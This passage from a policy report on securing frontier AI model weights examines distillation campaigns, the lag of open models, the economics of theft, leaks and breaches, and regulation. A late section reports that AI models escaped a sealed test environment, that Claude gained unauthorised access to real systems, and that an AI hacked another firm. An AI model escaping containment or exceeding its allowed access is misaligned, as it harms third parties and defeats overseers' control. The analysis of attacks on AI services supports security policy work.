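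People inside the large AI companies have made versions of this argument. In a memo that leaked in 2023, a Google researcher wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" and warned that Google's secrets would lose value as outsiders innovated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take the memo to mean that nothing fundamental stops one AI laboratory from overtaking another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, since "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and most technology companies were far from making it harder. He was arguing for publishing weights, not against protecting them. Theft is also easy partly because companies have not invested in preventing it.

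Among the three leading developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to making the argument a rule. Its framework allows it to lower a recommended security level when public models have similar capabilities and weaker protection. A cybersecurity blogger applied the same reasoning to access in a post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, complaining that Anthropic limits its Mythos 5 model to invited users while equally capable models "roam free". The US government has acted on the opposite view. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, which makes sense only if even a temporary lead is worth protecting.

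### How far behind the best open models are

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

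Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. But a thief could also remove the safeguards, so the comparison is a good way to judge what a theft would add.

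These scores do not show how many months behind the open models are, but the history of one skill gives a rough idea. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026. In mid-August the cybersecurity blogger considered GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, equally capable, and by October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. This suggests a lag of six to eight months, or two to four months if counted from June, when Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general release. The longer figure is more relevant to weight security, because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Any such figure depends heavily on the choice of model and task, as Kimi K3's weaker results in July show.

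### The scale of distillation

A distiller opens many accounts, often through intermediaries that hide its location, and asks questions chosen to bring out a skill such as coding. It saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like a busy customer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

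The answers are also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a rival would spend $150,000 on 10 billion tokens of answers, and it would still have to pay to train its own model. By comparison, a standard state operation can cost up to $10 million on RAND's scale.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed official accusation of distillation so far, in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how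 it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes their conclusion that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

China had already rejected similar accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an April White House memo on distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

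It is less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies' description implies a large share, but a company can rely heavily on distillation and still make important advances of its own. DeepSeek's early success does not settle the question. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, but they count distillation from reasoning models among those algorithms. DeepSeek also had substantial resources. Its well-known $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

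If distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress, the lag between closed and open models is short partly because closed developers have defended their public services badly, and they could lengthen it with better defenses. If Chinese developers have instead made most of their progress themselves, the lag will stay short whatever American companies do. The evidence from open models also overlaps with the evidence from distillation campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

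### What a thief gets by each route

| Route | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, ready to run without the developer's filters | The full method for building the next model |
| Distillation | Examples of the model's answers, to train another model on | Any ability that the answers do not reveal |
| Open-weight model | A whole model, free and usually legal to use | An advantage over anyone else who downloads it |
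| Stolen algorithmic secrets | Methods that may improve several generations of models | A finished model, and the chips, data and staff to train one |

Distillation gives a rival less than the weights would. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in the White House memo from April that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models. They make similar models and sell them at a lower price. That may be enough for a company that wants customers, but a state that wants the best available hacking tool would care more about the difference in capability.

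The difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights is largest for dangerous skills. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but broader misuse classifiers block some of its answers. Someone distilling Fable 5 can learn only from the answers that aren't blocked, while someone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

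Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model. Partly for this reason, they treat protecting the weights as part of protecting algorithmic secrets, and add further measures.

### Why algorithmic secrets leak differently

A developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An employee can accidentally give one away at a conference or a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining such secrets, compared with the 38 ways of getting closer to weights in RAND's 2024 report. Their experts thought many of the methods that work through people were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

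How easily a secret leaks depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where the developer keeps it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorize, but someone could overhear the basic idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a phone call. A secret's value is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to protect. Competitors can also learn some secrets without spying. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, they know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

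This supports part of the argument for discounting weight security, since even perfect weight security would not stop a researcher from leaving with a good idea. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who learned the method before it was published would have had no finished model, but could have improved every large model they trained afterwards. Someone without the chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it would have gained little, except perhaps by selling the method.

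Open models reduce how much a thief needs to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods for improving a model after its initial training are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public model. A leaked method is more useful to a thief when a strong open model is available. They also suggest a company could reasonably choose the fourth level of protection for its weights and only the second for its secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The secrets would be poorly protected, but a state would still have to train its own model instead of copying a finished one.

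### Models that outsiders cannot use

Distilling a model requires access to its answers, and an unreleased model may have no open equivalent. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, the more capable one, heavily to write software and automate engineering. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as writing that it did not "currently have plans to release this model externally". A foreign laboratory that wanted Model 2 would have had to steal it or build something as good.

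The advantage of an unreleased model can be small. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview. Distillers can begin work as soon as a company releases a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation campaign.

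The discounting argument is therefore strongest for models that have been on sale for months and weakest for those that only a developer's own staff can use. The SL5 Task Force applies its strictest rules to models that do a company's internal AI research. A developer that accepted the argument for its public models would still have a good reason to build a small, very secure facility for its newest internal model.

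### What a lead of several months is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that each year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold, while developers increase their training compute about fivefold. Together these give a fifteenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A three-month lag therefore means about a twofold gap in effective compute, and a six-month lag means almost a fourfold gap. When progress is faster, the same lag means a larger gap.

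Defenders can also use the time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic held back general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software. A state that had stolen the weights in February could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. By the time an open model could find the flaws, defenders would have had several months to fix them.

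A secure facility remains useful after an open developer matches one model, because it can protect the next. If open models are always six months behind, a state that steals every new model as soon as it is built stays level with the leader. Preventing those thefts would keep that state six months behind indefinitely, which is very different in an arms race from a single six-month delay.

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, gives a reason why the open lag may be the wrong measure for the most serious danger. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority. He considers it irrelevant to this danger whether that government's models have open weights. An open model is available to both sides, so it does not by itself put either ahead, but a stolen unreleased model could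 erase the leader's advantage.

The argument is much stronger when applied to a company's own finances. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 10% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $20 billion, so its expected loss was $2 billion a year. Suppose the loss builds up evenly over 24 months. If an equally good open model appears after six months, the theft causes only a quarter of the loss, and the expected loss falls to $500 million a year. The Gordon-Loeb ceiling on extra security spending falls from about $740 million a year to about $184 million.

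On the curve used in that example, the best amount for the company to spend falls to zero, because the first dollar of extra security would prevent only about 68 cents of expected loss. Extra spending would pay for itself only if the open model took more than about nine months to appear.

But when another $180 billion of possible damage to other people is included, the best amount for society of spending on protection is about $2.4 billion a year. If the open model again reduces all the losses to a quarter, that amount is still about $1.4 billion. A six-month lag can therefore be a sound reason for a company to buy no extra protection even when it is a poor reason for the public to accept that choice.

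### How blocking distillation makes theft more attractive

Closed developers have started to make distillation harder. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training an imitator. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model to paraphrase Claude's comments on its work between tool calls in fewer words when they are 50 to 500 tokens long.

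To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts, with and without the changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the changes clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In August Anthropic still described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. By October it had reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%, and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a similar fall for reasoning tokens.

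Cutting the data a distiller collects by 99% may reduce the copied ability by less than 99%. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the imitator. A campaign that would have collected a million transcripts would still have 10,000 after losing 99% of them. Distillers can also turn to another company's model, much as a weight thief can look for a less protected developer.

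If the defences do work, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, as Anthropic acknowledged in its August report.

Suppose a model's weights are worth $100 million to a rival, and distillation already gives it 70% of that value. Stealing the weights would add only $30 million. If an attempt costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, the expected gain of $6 million is less than the cost, so the rival does not try. If new defences against distillation cut that share to 30%, stealing the weights would add $70 million. The expected gain would rise to $14 million, and the attempt would become worthwhile.

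This is a prediction about attackers rather than an observation of them, but the logic is sound. It also weakens the argument for discounting weight security, because if abilities no longer leak easily through the public service, protecting the weights delays the spread of those abilities for longer.

However, developers are likely to close off distillation well before they can stop the states that might turn to stealing weights instead. A company can change what its service shows to customers within months, and it has a commercial reason to do so, because distilled models compete with its own. Reaching SL4, by contrast, takes years and brings in no sales.

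### Developers that publish their weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its full weights by 27 July. After publication it had nothing left to protect in that model, and no security measure could have recalled the copies. A thief who stole the weights a month earlier would have gained only a month's early access. A developer with this business model has little commercial reason to build SL4, so it is unlikely to follow closed competitors that do. Its releases also make SL4 less worthwhile for those competitors, because they shorten the time for which a stolen closed model offers something that open models don't.

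Some weight security is useful even to a company that has published every model so far, because it may not want to publish every model it has in training. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. If Moonshot found that a later model was much better at hacking, it could keep the weights private, but that would protect people only if nobody could steal them.

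Meta was an early leader in open models, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. METR found that Meta's 2025 safety framework included some measures for protecting weights. In August 2026, Meta became the latest company to disclose that its AI had hacked another firm, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A model that can hack a company needs protection before release, whether or not Meta later publishes it.

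## Leaks and thefts, and whether rivals tightened security afterwards

A developer that sees little commercial reason to protect its weights might change its mind after a theft at a competitor. Airlines and banks have adopted many safeguards only after a disaster at one company frightened the others. AI developers have had enough leaks, thefts and break-ins since 2023 to show whether they respond the same way.

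### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, there still appears to have been no such theft from a frontier developer. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation rather than weight theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

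Smaller companies have had model weights stolen or leaked. In October 2022, intruders copied files from NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, and the weights of its image model soon circulated online. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. NovelAI had built its image model on a public one, and Mistral described the leaked model as old, so neither case gave anyone a state-of-the-art system.

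The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. A state that steals weights has no reason to announce it, and the developer may not notice or may keep quiet. If only one theft in five becomes public, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that three thefts from frontier developers would all stay secret. Someone who initially thought no thefts and three thefts were equally likely should, after hearing of none, still give three thefts about a one-in-three chance.

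### The two incidents of 2023

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had already given out copies. Once the weights were public, Meta could not get them back.

Meta asked websites to remove the files but defended its way of releasing models. In July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, even commercially. The leak, the best-documented leak of model weights, had done Meta little visible harm. It may even have helped, because programmers quickly got the smaller models running on laptops and built tools for them.

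That same month, Meta and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. The timing fits a reaction to the leak, which two US senators had raised with Meta in June. But ChatGPT's success had already alarmed governments about AI in general, and the companies made other promises at the same time, such as testing their models and labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic also had little to learn from the leak, since neither was sending its best models' weights to outside researchers.

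The other incident of 2023 became public in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The *Times* reported that the hacker had read staff discussions about the design of OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the breach, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024).

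OpenAI's executives kept the breach quiet because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners, according to The Blaze. They therefore did not consider the theft of research secrets enough reason to disclose the breach.

It is hard to tell what OpenAI changed as a result of the breach. In April 2023, the same month executives told staff about it, the company launched a bug bounty programme that paid outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting security flaws. But ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* links the programme to a period of unrest over data security. In March, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. That public embarrassment explains the programme at least as well as the secret breach does.

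Competitors could not learn from the OpenAI breach until it became public, and by then OpenAI had presumably replaced much of the system that failed. In the year after the news came out, Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 controls and Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels. But both companies had already committed to safety frameworks at the Seoul summit before the story appeared, so the breach may not have prompted these steps.

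### Google's trade secrets

Between 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still employed at Google, he founded an AI company in China. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files could have helped a competitor build better computing systems, but they were not model weights.

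Google said it had strict safeguards against such thefts and announced no changes to them. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework two months after Ding was charged, but the link is doubtful. The Seoul summit took place the same month as the publication and could explain the timing. The framework's security levels are for model weights and would not have covered the chip designs and software that Ding took.

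Among Google's rivals, OpenAI published proposals in May 2024 for securing AI infrastructure, including chips that keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board. Both moves could be reactions to the Google case, but OpenAI had other reasons to want to look more responsible. RAND had published its report on weight security in May, and OpenAI was under heavy criticism over safety after several senior researchers left.

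### DeepSeek and OpenAI's clampdown

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 led to the best-documented case of a frontier developer tightening security in response to a competitor. The release involved no known theft of weights or secrets. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which requires only the answers that customers can see.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted what its employees could learn about one another's projects, moved some of its technology to offline computers, installed fingerprint checks in parts of its offices and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. The newspaper said OpenAI had begun the clampdown before DeepSeek released its R1 model and sped it up afterwards. DeepSeek's success therefore seems to have changed the timing of these measures more than the decision to adopt them.

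The measures also did not address the complaint, since fingerprint checks do not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers. They still made some sense, because DeepSeek had shown that a competitor with good engineers could quickly catch up with a new kind of model. That made the methods behind the next one more worth guarding.

Anthropic would probably have activated its ASL-3 protections, and Google DeepMind would probably have revised its framework, even if DeepSeek had not released R1. Anthropic activated the protections four months after R1, but it had published its plans for them in October 2024 and activated them because of what Claude Opus 4 might be able to do. Google DeepMind's revised framework appeared about two weeks after R1, too soon to be a response.

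### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint was about trade secrets and did not allege that he had taken Grok's weights. In September, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it.

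Neither xAI nor any competitor is publicly known to have changed its security afterwards. A lawsuit can deter other employees from stealing, but only if the company can catch thieves and bring them to court. It would not deter someone who copies weights for a foreign government and then leaves the country.

The suits made public details that developers rarely volunteer. Ding's indictment and trial likewise revealed far more about what he took than Google had. But a company preparing for court has reason to be careful about what else it tells its competitors, especially when one of them is the defendant.

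### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a group got in through a third-party contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's own account from August, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies used models outside their assigned work.

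These accounts probably describe one event, since they agree on the month, the model and the involvement of contractors. The dates fit too. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card, a document describing the model and its tests, on 7 April. Anthropic says the contractors' route gave access to the model for about two weeks, until an outsider tipped the company off. If the route was first used on launch day, the tip came around 21 April.

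The accounts differ on whether the users were the contractors themselves or a group that relied on a contractor's access. One group could have included both contractors and people who relied on their access. Two separate groups reaching the same restricted model through contractors in the same month would be a surprising coincidence, but no public account rules this out.

Nobody took the weights or customer data, or reached Anthropic's core networks. The users could query the model without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, but they could not copy it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the access route the same day. This ended the harm completely, which would have been impossible if the users had copied the weights.

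In April, Anthropic also turned its biological filters back on for contractors, after eleven months off. It may have found that fault while investigating the tip, since both problems involved the same platforms. Anthropic concluded that the filter failure made other, similar problems more likely. It also acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its contractors.

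Anthropic says its company-wide hardening effort began in early April. If the tip came around 21 April, it came too late to explain the effort. Two mistakes in March fit the timing better. One made information about Mythos Preview public earlier than Anthropic intended, and the other exposed the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic does not list either mistake among its published reasons for the effort, and those reasons would have justified the effort without them.

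The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, even though Anthropic had disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Competitors may have checked privately, but outsiders cannot tell what they found or fixed.

### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

On 13 September 2026, the security company Hacktron announced that its researchers had used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that this gave them information about where OpenAI stores and manages its source code. They also got into an OpenAI discussion forum. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) adds that they took over several employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository, where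 they proposed a harmless change as proof and then stopped.

OpenAI paid the team a $6,500 bounty on 1 September, so the intrusion happened no later than that day. Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report.

Three researchers got from their first look to the repository in less than 72 hours, which is at most nine days of one person's time. RAND's second class of attacker is one capable person working for several weeks, so a system at SL2 should probably have stopped an operation of this size. Claude may have made the team far more productive than RAND assumed in 2024, but real attackers can use such models too.

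CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the case as evidence of how vulnerable frontier developers are. The case supports that claim for staff accounts and source code, but it does not show that Hacktron could have stolen any weights, which OpenAI protects with further controls, including multi-person approval for unreleased models. The case fits the reported rating of just below SL3 if that rating mainly describes the systems that hold the weights.

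On 2 November, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from a company called Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Four days later it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI also raised its top bug bounty to nearly $172,000 that month, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026).

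Hiring the people who broke in is good evidence that the incident mattered to OpenAI. The larger bounty is weaker evidence. OpenAI had already raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, and the new maximum is for exceptional critical flaws, so Hacktron might not have earned it. The sprint is also weaker evidence, because OpenAI had run one before. The company had released a model with "Critical" hacking ability in September, so it would have needed better testing even if Hacktron had never looked at its systems.

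Hacktron made its announcement less than three months ago, too recently to judge whether competitors have tightened security in response. In October, friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software, a discouraging early sign that Anthropic had not closed every route of this kind a month after OpenAI's trouble became public. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run partly to protect its weights, but Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

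### What victims and competitors changed

In this table, "victim" includes OpenAI in the DeepSeek case, although it lost nothing from inside the company as far as anyone knows.

| Incident | Became public | What others obtained | What the victim changed | What competitors changed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Within days | Weights | Published its next model's weights | Promised the White House to protect weights, amid wider alarm about AI |
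| OpenAI messaging breach, 2023 | July 2024 | Staff messages about its technology | Started a bug bounty, probably for other reasons | Nothing traceable to the breach |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | March 2024 | Secrets about chips and software | Announced nothing | OpenAI proposed new security measures, amid other pressures |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | At once | Model answers, according to OpenAI | Sped up an existing clampdown | Anthropic activated ASL-3, as already planned |
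| xAI engineer, 2025 | August 2025 | Secrets about Grok, allegedly | Sued; announced no new protections | Nothing known |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Spring 2026, with details in August | Use of the model | Closed the route the same day | Nothing comparable published |
| Hacktron, 2026 | September 2026 | Staff accounts and a code repository | Fixed the flaws, then hired Hacktron | Too early to tell |

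In the two most recent cases, the victims fixed the specific fault, and OpenAI also hired outside testers. None of the seven incidents clearly led a competitor to protect its weights better. When competitors did tighten security, a stronger model, a government request or an existing plan explains the change at least as well as the incident does.

This doesn't prove that the incidents had no effect. A security chief might have used the news about Ding to win a larger budget without the company saying so publicly. Several incidents together may also have worried executives more than any single one would have. But a large effect should have left some public evidence, and so far nobody has published any.

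Anthropic did respond to a different kind of incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted it to investigate its own tests, where it found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. It published the cases on 30 July and strengthened its test environments. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with their hacking safeguards weakened to follow practices such as cutting off internet access by default and watching each test as it runs.

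OpenAI's disclosure was useful because it came quickly and described something Anthropic could look for in its own records. The damage was also visible, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company. The incidents in the table mostly lacked these features.

### Why developers learn little from each other's incidents

The longest delays before disclosure were more than a year. The public learned about Ding's theft ten months or more after he copied most of the files, and about OpenAI's breach after roughly 15 months or longer. Frontier developers rebuild their systems so often that by then a competitor may no longer have the same weakness, or may have it in a place the old report would not help it find. Delays have been shorter in more recent cases. Hacktron, for example, published its findings within two weeks of receiving its bounty.

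None of the incidents caused visible large-scale damage. Nobody is known to have used LLaMA's leaked weights for a catastrophic attack, and the Mythos Preview users apparently did no serious harm. In the April incident, the route had been open for several weeks before a stranger pointed it out to Anthropic, which then contained it in 90 minutes. An executive can read that quick response as a success, but it would have made no difference if weights had been stolen and the theft had gone unnoticed for as long.

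The incidents are also a poor guide to whether developers need SL4, because the operations that would justify it are the ones victims are least likely to notice. The known cases involved employees, contractors, a lone hacker, a competitor's customer accounts and friendly researchers. Only the Ding case has an established link to a state's interests, and it concerned one employee, not a large intelligence operation. A developer that applied every lesson from these cases would improve its staff monitoring, contractor access controls and ordinary account security, which are mostly SL2 and SL3 measures. It would have little reason to buy shielded rooms or new chips.

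Finally, no independent body investigates these incidents on behalf of all developers. One possible model is the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. After hackers linked to China read American officials' email in Microsoft's cloud in 2023, the board investigated, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and made recommendations for all large cloud companies. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is the independent review Anthropic planned with METR after its July incidents, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, and the review is about its models' behaviour.

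### What sharing through the Frontier Model Forum has added

The industry's own remedy is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, after the LLaMA leak and the breach of OpenAI's messages. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have since signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's director, Meserole, told the US Congress in June 2026 that the agreement was the first of its kind.

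A private channel could solve part of the problem, because a company that will not publish the details of a break-in might still send them to five competitors, who could check their own systems the same week. The Forum also wants members to share a few important reports instead of many trivial ones, so that security teams do not miss the important ones.

The law may discourage developers from saying much. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves, and an agreement that each would delay its next model until it had fixed a flaw could look like cartel behavior. Export-control law may restrict sharing technical details with foreign citizens. Meserole asked for clear guidance on both. He also wanted companies to know when the government might have to disclose information they had given it voluntarily.

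Neither xAI nor the Chinese developers belong to the Forum, so a warning about a flaw in widely used software might not reach some of the companies that need it. xAI has also accused a Forum member in court of stealing its secrets, which makes xAI less likely to report its own weaknesses to that member.

No public evidence shows that the Forum's channel has led any member to protect its weights better. In testimony, Meserole did not name an incident that members had shared or a defence they had changed because of one. The channel is private, so it may have had effects that outsiders can't see. The Forum could publish a yearly count of the serious incidents members reported and of the members that changed a control in response, which would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

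## What laws and government buyers have required

Customers, competition and other companies' mishaps have done little to push frontier developers past SL3. A government could order them to go further. So far, three American states have required developers to describe how they protect their weights and to do what they describe, which is much easier than reaching a set level. The European Union asks for somewhat more, but none of the rules in this table sets a RAND level that a developer must reach.

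| Rule | Duty on weight security | Attackers it names | Who checks | Largest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Provide "adequate" protection; signatories also set a goal and apply listed measures or equivalents | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
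| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes it | "Internal or external parties" | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | The same | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | The same | Outside auditor and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

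### Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to protect both the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

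Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover insiders, criminals and other non-state outsiders, and "other expected threat actors". The chapter does not name states in this list, but a developer that publicly expects states to target its weights, as Anthropic does, would struggle to argue that they are not expected. It could still argue that the risk from them is acceptable, because the chapter initially leaves that judgement to the developer.

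The chapter also lists specific measures. A signatory keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, checks the backgrounds of people who could read them, and reviews at least every six months who has access. It also uses confidential computing "as appropriate". A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective. The list resembles parts of RAND's SL2 and SL3, plus one important item from SL4, confidential computing, which a company can argue is not appropriate in its case. The list does not call for isolated networks or shielded rooms.

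An earlier draft of the Code seems to have been stricter. METR's first compliance template for companies called for security meeting "at least RAND SL3". METR replaced that template in August 2025 and described an older version as based on the Code's third draft (METR, 2025). The final Code cites RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance. Signatories must tell the AI Office how far their measures align with such guidance, but they can report that the measures align with SL2.

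The Code also exempts a model from all the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This reflects a version of the argument that open models make secrecy pointless. If open models are about six months behind, a developer could lawfully stop protecting a model about six months after building it. That is reasonable for the old model alone, but less reasonable if the same machines also store the new one.

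Signatories have to give the AI Office unredacted reports, unless national security law requires redactions, so European officials can read caveats that Anthropic withholds from the public. Those officials may not have enough staff to act on what they read. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and called the need for more technical talent urgent. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

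### Why the state laws reward modest promises

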